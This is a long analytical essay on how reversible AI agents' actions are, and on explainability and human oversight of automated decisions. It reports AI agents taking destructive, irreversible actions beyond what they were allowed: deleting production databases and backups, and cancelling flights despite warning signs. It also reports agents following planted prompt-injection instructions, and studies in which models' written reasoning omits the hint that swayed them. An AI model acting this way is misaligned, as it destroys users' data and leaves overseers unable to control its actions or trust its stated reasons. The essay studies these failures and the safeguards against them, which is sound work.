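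One of their theoretical results is less convincing. They define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and conclude that a task of n steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)·n steps that are costly or impossible to undo. With 20 tools, five of them in the two worse classes, a 300-step task would contain at least 75 such steps on average. But this holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. If an agent spends 299 steps drafting an email and one step sending it, only the last step is hard to undo.

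### Do the classes hold up?

Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools with help from AI. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. They then reviewed 150 of the tools. The reviewer lacked the information to rate two of these. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

A match rate of 51 percent is poor, and the check wasn't independent. The reviewer, Sufi, co-wrote the paper and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. The paper discloses this and states that the figure measures neither accuracy nor agreement between people. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry had put in R1, yet the review gave only two tools that rating. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change. A strict reader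 can nearly always imagine that someone did, and would therefore rate hardly anything as exactly restorable.

Toolmakers can already label a tool as read-only or destructive, so a separate registry is useful only if it adds information that those labels lack. When Waghmare and Sufi converted such labels into the registry's classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of 481 comparable tools. The conversion never produced R2, the class for actions that can be compensated, because the labels can't express that. But the registry was a draft that its own reviewer often disagreed with, so the comparison can't show which of the two is right.

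The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, because they tested what happened instead of what someone thought would happen. In one set, an agent edited a file, a second person edited it later, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

- Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second person's work every time.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since kept the later work, but left the agent's mistake in place.
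- Merging the versions removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file alone.

In a similar result with a database, an agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state, but the added row was lost. A test that only compares the database before and after would count this as a perfect recovery.

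Recovery also depended on details that an agent is unlikely to know, so closing a tab doesn't have a single reversibility class. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims and ran them on made-up files, one change at a time. The cases show that some undo procedures fail, but not how often undoing fails in real use.

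### Two deleted databases

Two incidents from 2026 show how recovery works when nobody has planned it. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the first in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a list of what already exists. Grigorev had just changed computers and left the list on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything again.

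He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old list across. The agent replaced the current list with the old one and used Terraform to delete everything on it. This seemed sensible because Terraform had created the duplicates, but the old list described a live platform with two and a half years of students' homework. The deletion removed both the database and its automatic backups.

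Grigorev paid about 10 percent more on his AWS bill for faster support, and AWS staff found a copy he couldn't see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev mostly blamed himself, for letting the agent run the commands and relying on backups he had never fully tested.

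In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume, which it guessed belonged only to the test environment. The deletion took about nine seconds and seemed to erase the backups too.

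The disruption had lasted 30 hours when the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the database, heard about it. His staff then restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway attributed the recovery to the separate off-site copies it keeps in case of a disaster at a data centre.

The same deletion would have been easy to undo if made through Railway's website, which waited 48 hours before erasing anything. The programming interface that the agent used erased the volume at once. Railway has since given both the same 48-hour delay (Railway, 2026). Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depended on the route the agent took. PocketOS seems not to have known this, and the agent seems to have acted without that information.

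Both deletions turned out to be R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, because only the supplier could reverse them. Beforehand, nobody could have counted on the supplier being able to do so, and Grigorev thought for hours that the data might be gone for good.

Deleted data can't be counted on to come back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, a Swedish production lost the finished edit of a whole season in October 2026 when its backup system also failed, and had to cut the season again from the raw footage. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

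### Whether agents hold back

Outside safeguards would matter less if agents recognised irreversible actions and stopped by themselves. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The second task in each pair is the same as the first except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. An agent passes only if it does the first task and declines or asks a question on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can't score above 25 percent.

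Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly level at 59.4 percent. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the cases where they should act, but held back in only 59.1 percent of the cases where they should not.

The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved changing data and 61.8 percent of those that only asked for information. Saving a new file also changes data, so this comparison doesn't quite test irreversibility. But some failures were irreversible in the ordinary sense. Seven models cancelled a flight and only afterwards pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the warning sign came up during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the model had seen it.

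Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested newer models as well and got a more encouraging result. They gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation of a named customer, with a tool that would do it irreversibly. Sometimes two reservations fitted the name, so the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The researchers varied how much the agent's search revealed, and measured how often it went ahead anyway. They ran 36 earlier models and three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

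| What exists and what the search shows | Earlier models acted (%) | Newest models acted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80 | 96–100 |
| Two, only the first shown | 79 | 93–100 |
| Two, the first shown with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Two, both shown | 20 | 0 |

When the search results included a second reservation in their count, the newest models always looked it up and then never acted without asking. That is a large improvement, at least on this kind of mistake. But when the results gave no sign of a second reservation, the models cancelled the one they saw nearly every time. However cautious they were, they could not have known that it might be the wrong one.

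Zhao and colleagues took a standard test in which agents serve a shop's customers, and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one being served. When the search returned only the second customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search require a street address before returning any account. When users knew their address and gave it truthfully, this change made the mistake impossible, and agents finished about as many tasks as they did when only one customer had that name and postcode.

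Another of their experiments complicates the usual advice to make actions reversible. They told 13 earlier models that the action could be undone and gave them a tool for undoing it. Models that had previously held back acted more often. This is a problem because 11 of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two told the user about the second reservation in at most half of their runs.

An undo tool can leave the user worse off if it leads an agent to take more risks and the user doesn't find out about all the resulting mistakes. Suppose (with invented figures) that an agent makes 20 mistakes a month at 500 euros each, which comes to 10,000 euros. An undo tool cuts the cost of a mistake to 10 euros if the user finds out about it, but the agent now makes 40 a month. The monthly cost falls to 400 euros if the user finds out about all of them, but rises to 20 × 10 + 20 × 500 = 10,200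 euros if the user finds out about only half.

### Interruptions and missed errors

An agent can ask a person before taking an action that is hard to reverse, but every question takes time, and people who get too many stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But at that rate, a person has to stay alert through about 13 acceptable requests for each one they refuse.

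Waghmare and Sufi measured the trade-off on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted how often three rules would have interrupted 1,209 ordinary runs. They also looked at 29 runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent was reading and the agent had followed them, and counted how often each rule would have made the agent ask before the harmful action:

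| When the agent must ask | Interruptions in ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any change to data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Before changes, and before sending anything out after reading data | 1,904 | 29 |

Going from the first rule to the second catches nine more harmful actions but adds 808 interruptions. The third rule catches another 11 and adds only nine interruptions, because it considers what the agent did earlier in the session instead of judging each call in isolation. Its perfect score should be read cautiously, since all 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The analysis also measures only whether the agent would have asked, not whether the person would have refused.

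People can catch more of an agent's irreversible mistakes when it asks them for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 8 are irreversible. If a person spends 10 seconds reviewing each action, the work takes nearly three hours, and suppose they catch 40 percent of the irreversible mistakes. Now suppose a classifier picks out 90 percent of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 20 others. The person then reviews about 27 actions in under five minutes. If they catch 80 percent of the mistakes among the irreversible actions flagged, they catch 72 percent of all irreversible mistakes. The classifier would have to miss more than half of the irreversible actions before reviewing everything worked better.

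Anthropic argues in its February study that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, but its argument is sound for reversible work, because a person who spots a mistake late can still correct it. The argument works much less well for the 0.8 percent of actions that can't be reversed. Nobody watching the agent at PocketOS could have stepped in within nine seconds, so an agent has to pause for approval before it takes an action like that.

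The pause can sometimes be a waiting period, like Railway's, rather than a question. The agent can then carry on working, but somebody still has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

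## Explainability: whether the decision can be explained afterwards

People use the word "explanation" for what a system did, why it did it, and whether it was justified. Much of the disagreement about explainability comes from treating these as one thing. After an AI agent deletes a database, for example, its log records which commands it ran and when, but not why it chose them or whether it should have deleted anything.

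### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that a borrower will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 5 percent. (All the figures are invented.) One applicant has large debts, started a new job eight months ago and has never missed a payment. The model starts from the average risk of 3 percent, adds 2.5 points for the debts and 2.5 for the new job, and takes off 1 point for the clean payment history. That makes 7 percent, so the bank refuses. It could explain this in four ways:

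- A record of what happened: on 3 March, version 12 of the model received these facts and estimated a risk of 7 percent. The software sent a refusal, and no employee looked at the case.
- An account of the mechanism: the debts and the new job raised the estimate from 3 to 8 percent, and the payment history lowered it to 7.
- A justification by reasons: above a risk of 5 percent the bank loses money on average, and a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too.
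- Advice on what would have changed the result: after a year in the job, the model would no longer have added 2.5 points for it. The estimate would have been 4.5 percent, and the bank would have lent the money.

The applicant needs the record to check the facts, the advice to decide what to do next, and the justification to judge whether the rule is fair. An auditor needs the justification for the rule and thousands of records to see whether the bank applied the rule consistently. An engineer looking for a fault needs the mechanism and enough of the record to reproduce the case.

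An organisation can understand how a method works without being able to justify its use, or the reverse. Anyone could follow Robodebt's method, which divided a year's income by 26, but nobody could justify it. Doctors can justify prescribing lithium as a mood stabiliser because it works, although nobody is certain how. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats providing information about a decision and justifying it as separate stages of holding someone to account.

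*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* divides the explanation of a model's mechanism into how training produced the model and why the model gave a particular output. The applicant wants to know why the estimate was 7 percent. An auditor who suspects discrimination may also want to know why the model learned to add 2.5 points for a new job, since that could penalise people returning from parental leave.

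Several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the bank chooses which to mention in its advice. Advice also goes out of date. If the bank retrains its model in June, it may again refuse an applicant who comes back in July with a full year in the job. The bank could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for six months, but it would then have to keep the old model running.

### The argument for requiring explanations

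The usual argument for treating explainability as a limit on automation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve reasons for decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Reasons make it possible to find errors and contest them.
3. Some automated systems can't give true reasons.
4. So those systems shouldn't make decisions that seriously affect people.

Premise 1 is hard to reject outright. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, few people would tolerate a lender that decided by flipping a coin, even if applicants could try another lender. The textbook attributes this to respect for the people affected and for the seriousness of the decision.

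But a school with 100 places and 300 equally eligible children may reasonably draw lots, and then nobody can say why one child got a place and another didn't. The parents still deserve a justification for using a lottery and a record showing that the school followed that policy and nobody rigged the draw. The premise therefore supports a right to these two kinds of explanation more strongly than a right to know the mechanism.

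Premise 2 is well supported for simple factual errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers what happens if staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

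1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73 percent

A defendant can spot a wrong entry from the completed form alone. Knowing the mechanism would help to show whether the entry affected the decision.

Explanations are less helpful for catching errors when the reader is a professional supervising the machine. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that people using models that highlight explainability seem less able to notice and correct major errors, perhaps because the explanations make them overconfident. An applicant knows facts about their own life that the model may have wrong, but a busy doctor may know little that would help them question a plausible explanation.

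The reason given for one decision is also little help in finding errors in the rule. An applicant refused because of a new job can't tell whether the bank refuses too many people with new jobs. An auditor would need to examine many cases and their outcomes to find out.

### Whether machines' explanations are true

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the kind of explanation. Any well-built system can keep a true record, but it is much harder to get a true account of the mechanism from a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The usual approach is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

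Rudin argues that when a bank uses a simple model to explain a complicated one, some of the explanations must be wrong. If the simple model matched the complicated one in every case, the bank could use it instead. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, the explanations are wrong in the other 10 percent, and an applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

An imitation can reproduce a model's results using different factors, and so explain them wrongly. The news organisation ProPublica built a model of COMPAS's scores that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. In another of Rudin's examples, maps showing which parts of a photograph influenced an image classifier looked almost the same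 for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Explanation methods also disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often differ about which factors mattered most to the same prediction. A small example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a model puts everyone's risk at 2 percent, except for people with both large debts and a new job, whose risk it puts at 8 percent. An applicant has both. There are at least three ways to calculate how much the debts contributed:

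- Take the debts away from this applicant, and the risk falls by 6 points.
- Add the debts to someone who has neither problem, and the risk doesn't change.
- Average the effect of adding the debts before and after the new job, as a popular method called Shapley values does, and the answer is 3 points.

All three calculations are correct answers to different questions, so a bank that is free to choose among them can pick the one that makes its refusal look best.

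But Rudin's argument doesn't rule out true statements about a single case. The bank can change the applicant's time in the job from eight months to twelve, run the model again and see whether it approves the loan. If it does, the advice is true of that model, however complicated the model is. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes early methods for doing this with a refused loan, which measure how much the inputs would have to change for the model to approve it.

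*No silver bullet* argues that even when a model is simple enough to interpret, the reasons people read off it by eye can include any number of unnecessary conditions. For example, someone who follows the branches of a decision tree to a refusal may pass five tests, although two of them were enough to guarantee the result. The paper proposes having a computer find a set of conditions that guarantees the result and from which none can be dropped. A computer can do this quickly for decision trees.

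### Reasons that language models and people give

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this explanation may omit something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

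Both models are old, and they were tested with hints in a quiz, not with loan applications. But Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that a 2025 review by Barez and colleagues also concluded that written reasoning is "frequently unfaithful" to the computation behind the answer. Keswani and colleagues add that researchers still don't know whether the faithfulness of written reasoning can ever be fully assessed.

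A bank can run a version of the hint test itself, for example by changing only the postcode in 1,000 old applications and putting them through the language model again. If 50 decisions change and the stated reasons never mention the postcode, those reasons are incomplete. The test can catch only the influences that somebody thinks to check.

People do badly on a very similar test. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had played a part when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a general theory of what would be a sensible reason, rather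 than by observing their own thinking.

In both the stocking and hint studies, the researchers had arranged the influence and could check whether the explanation included it. However, the tasks are too different to compare the percentages. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one, which may make them look worse at explaining their choices than they are. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that people's reports of their own reasoning, though imperfect, are more accurate than many other ways of finding out how they decide.

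### Are machines held to a stricter standard?

Some doctors think it would be unfair to demand more explanation from a machine than from the person it replaces. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* observes that intensive-care specialists decide whom to admit partly by intuition, and that colleagues often don't ask them for the kind of explanation they expect from an AI system.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison with an individual mind. Banks and welfare offices usually have written rules, files and appeals rather than letting one person decide as they please. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's argument that these systems require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". People didn't expect an official's written reasons to report the official's thoughts accurately.

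This is a good answer to the claim that people are black boxes too, but it also weakens the case against machines. If written reasons are valuable because someone else can check them against the facts and the rules, a machine's reasons can be too, however it reached the decision. If a refusal cites debts of 600 euros a month and a published limit of 500, the applicant can dispute either figure.

Machines are easier to test than people. A bank can put the same case through a model a hundred times, changing one fact each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the case by the second attempt. But writing a careful justification takes an official time and may make them reconsider, while a language model can produce a persuasive justification for either decision in seconds. It therefore seems reasonable to require more testing of a machine's reasons than of a person's, but not an explanation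 of its mechanism, since nobody could give one for a person.

### London's case for proven accuracy

The conclusion in step 4 doesn't follow if the alternative to a system that can't explain itself is worse. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. As *“Just” accuracy?* summarises it, medical knowledge is so incomplete that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common, and accuracy demonstrated in tests matters most. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

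London adds that good explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they had a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London would therefore let hospitals use an opaque system, but only for the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

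*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports one of several replies, the objection that evidence about models transfers less well than evidence about drugs. A model that did well in one hospital can fail in another in the same city, because the patients and the records differ. The Epic sepsis model fits this objection, since its scores indicated different risks at different sites. But the objection is mainly a reason to test a model in each hospital, which London would accept.

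*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects that drugs are the wrong comparison. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can go wrong. The X-ray example supports requiring some knowledge of a model's typical failures, which is much less than a full account of its mechanism.

The hardest case for London is a neural network trained on hospital records. It predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

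London replies that the network had learned to predict who dies under normal treatment and did so accurately, and that the error would be to use it to answer a different question. London is right, but testing the network's accuracy on the old records would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was correct. Researchers could see the problem because more readable models showed the effect of asthma directly. A trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the system could also have exposed it, but might have harmed some of them. So a readable model can be an easy way to find out that a test measured the wrong thing.

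London's argument also works better for diagnosis than for allocation. If an opaque system finds a tumour that a doctor would have missed, the patient has little to complain about. But a patient who goes without a kidney because the system gave the only one to somebody else can object to the rule it followed. Proven accuracy doesn't fully answer that objection, because people can disagree about whether the system should, for example, maximise years of life or favour those who have waited longest. *"Just" accuracy?* argues for similar reasons that fairness in dividing scarce medical resources requires explainability. However, the patient mainly needs a justification, and a hospital could publish and defend its priorities even if it used an opaque model to estimate survival.

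### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The choice between London's position and its critics' arises only if readable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. Rudin calls this supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, and recommends models that are interpretable from the start. These models have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few factors, that lets people see how they reach their results.

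The answer depends a lot on the kind of data:

| Data | Example | Does a readable model lose accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Tables with meaningful columns | Income, debts and payment history | Often very little |
| Images | Scans and photographs | Often, though Rudin thinks some designs avoid it |
| Very many measurements with complex interactions | Genetic data | Often |
| Free text | Letters and case notes | Probably, if the model must read the text itself |

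Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. A model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more inputs.

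That last result may partly reflect how hard arrests are to predict, since a complicated model can't gain much from extra inputs that contain little information. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but the projects listed are mostly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where data often comes in tables. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, however, argues that many real problems in genomics can't be modelled adequately in a readable form.

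When a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the size of the gap matters. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. The readable one catches 75 percent of cases and the opaque one 85 percent, so among 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the opaque model would catch 100 more. According to the article, such gaps often come from investing too little in readable models. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a hospital choosing between two existing products this year. The hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each model gives, because a model can catch more cases just by raising more alarms.

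A bank's choice is usually easier. Suppose an opaque model makes 800 errors in 20,000 loan decisions and a readable one makes 840. If each error costs 3,000 euros, the opaque model saves 120,000 euros a year. But if staff and applicants can find and correct 60 more errors with the readable model before those errors do harm, the readable model is 60,000 euros cheaper than the opaque one.

When an application includes a letter from an employer, the bank can divide the work. A language model can extract the salary and starting date, which no short list of rules can do, and a simple scorecard can then make the decision. The applicant can check the extracted facts against the letter, and the scorecard's points show how those facts led to the decision. This approach fails if the important facts don't fit the scorecard's columns, just as "no foot problems" did not fit the amputee.

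### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues asked 150 people in the United States to compare three imaginary AI systems and to assume that all three were equally accurate. The first couldn't explain its decisions truthfully. The second could, but its reasoning felt foreign. The third could too, and it reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. In five of 16 situations, including bail, military targeting and the allocation of scarce medical treatment, a clear majority preferred the system with humanlike reasoning. For predicting the weather, many had no preference.

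In one part of the survey, participants imagined running a hospital that used AI to choose who gets a kidney transplant when staff were short. Most rated accuracy as essential. Over half rated truthful explanations of how the system decides as essential or very desirable, and about half wanted the system to decide as they would if they had enough time and information. They most preferred a humanlike system that they could easily understand and modify.

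This supports the idea that people value true explanations for their own sake, since equal accuracy removed one practical reason to want them. But participants may not have believed that the systems were equally accurate, and the description of the humanlike one was rather flattering. They also took the place of the administrator rather than the patient. The survey can't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, such as whether they would choose a readable system that saved 90 patients out of 100 over an opaque one that saved 92.

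### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under Article 15, someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

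Under EU law, a credit score can count as a decision even if it looks like a prediction in the terms used earlier. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that the score itself is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This largely prevents a credit agency from arguing that it only calculates the score and that the bank decides.

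In February 2025, the court explained what counts as "meaningful information". An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit was very good. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the ruling as requiring a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the person an algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

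According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, an expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's. Those details would suit an auditor or an engineer, but the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough for the person affected. It also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

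The ruling mostly concerns the record, an outline of the mechanism, and advice. It doesn't require the company to show that its principles are good. Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the right, because a company that relies on them must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court found, in October 2019, that the company had broken the law in a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract.

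These articles may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early Council draft seems to have dropped that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply in December 2026.

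Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than the GDPR's Article 22 in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the system's help.

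Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the high-risk rules. An amendment that the Parliament approved in June 2026 has since postponed those rules (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The agreed text moves them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

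Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so its start date doesn't appear to have changed. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. An applicant who invokes it before December 2027 may well be told that it doesn't yet cover any system. Digital Policy Alert notes that the amendment also sets new dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Until that duty applies, some people won't know that such a system was used, so they won't know to ask for an explanation.

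### What American law requires for refused credit

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a model decides, even if the model is hard to explain. Because the duty is in the Act itself, a regulator can't remove it by withdrawing guidance.

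These reasons are less useful to an applicant than the advice the EU court suggested. An American lender can satisfy the rule by citing "length of employment", if that was a main reason, without saying whether another four months in the job would have been enough.

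## What keeping a decision with people achieves

Under the checklists, a decision that fails one of the four tests usually goes to a person, on the assumption that a person is safer. People might be safer because they decide better than the machine or because they catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas many times, and the results are rather discouraging. But there are other reasons to leave a decision to a person, even if the machine would get more cases right.

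### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

The best-known reason is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision, a line people usually trace to a 1979 IBM training manual. Deleting a program punishes nobody, but a director who closes a hospital ward can face questions at a public meeting and lose the job over the answers.

The IBM rule's premise is true, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A bank can answer for its credit model without an employee deciding each loan. Adding a person to every case can even weaken accountability, because it gives the organisation someone junior to blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, despite having admitted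 that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A better rule would require a named person to answer for what the system does and give that person the power to change or withdraw it.

Another reason to leave some decisions to people is that they involve a choice between values. Closing a ward may mean better equipment for most patients but longer journeys for elderly ones. No test can show that a machine has weighed these correctly, since reasonable people disagree about the right weights. The choice should therefore belong to whoever has the best right to make it, and a health authority that answers to an elected government has a better claim than a software supplier.

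However, legitimacy is a strong reason for people to set the rules, but a weaker one for them to decide every case. If a parliament decides that kidneys go to whoever has waited longest, a program that sorts patients by date follows that decision more faithfully than a surgeon who makes exceptions. Many people who decide cases, such as loan officers, have no mandate from voters either. Legitimacy still matters in individual cases because rules leave gaps, and whoever fills them makes a little policy each time.

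Finally, some people may be owed judgment by another person. A parent who could lose custody of a child may want to be heard by someone who understands what that loss means, even if the outcome would be the same. But human decision-makers often don't provide such a hearing. An official who skims a file for two minutes hasn't heard the person it concerns, and a claimant who waits three months for a proper hearing might have preferred a correct answer on the first day.

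One solution is to let the person affected choose between a quick automated answer and a hearing. Green points out that when rights of this kind apply only after the decision, they burden people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. The offer would work better if it came before the decision took effect.

### What people are willing to delegate

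Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people which tasks they would give to an AI system. They collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, covering 100 tasks. Each participant rated one task for motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, and then chose one of four degrees of delegation:

1. The person does it alone.
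2. The person leads and the AI assists.
3. The AI leads and the person assists.
4. The AI does it alone.

The most common choice was 2, and no task averaged 3.5 or higher. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, diagnosing flu averaged 2.4, and jury duty and explaining a cancer diagnosis both averaged 1.4.

Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking an expert. Trust that the AI would protect their interests and share their values came next. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. After Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests, the harm from failure and the need to understand the AI's reasons had no statistically significant correlation with people's choices.

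This result is surprising if the usual criteria, which emphasise explainability and the seriousness of errors among other things, reflect what the public wants. But each task's average comes from only four or five people, who often disagreed with each other. The survey is also old, and if trust in the machine's ability matters most, people may well delegate more now that machines are much more capable.

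Newer evidence is patchy. The survey by Keswani and colleagues compared AI systems with each other, not with people. Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new users to let it work without approval for each action, but programming is unusually forgiving of mistakes.

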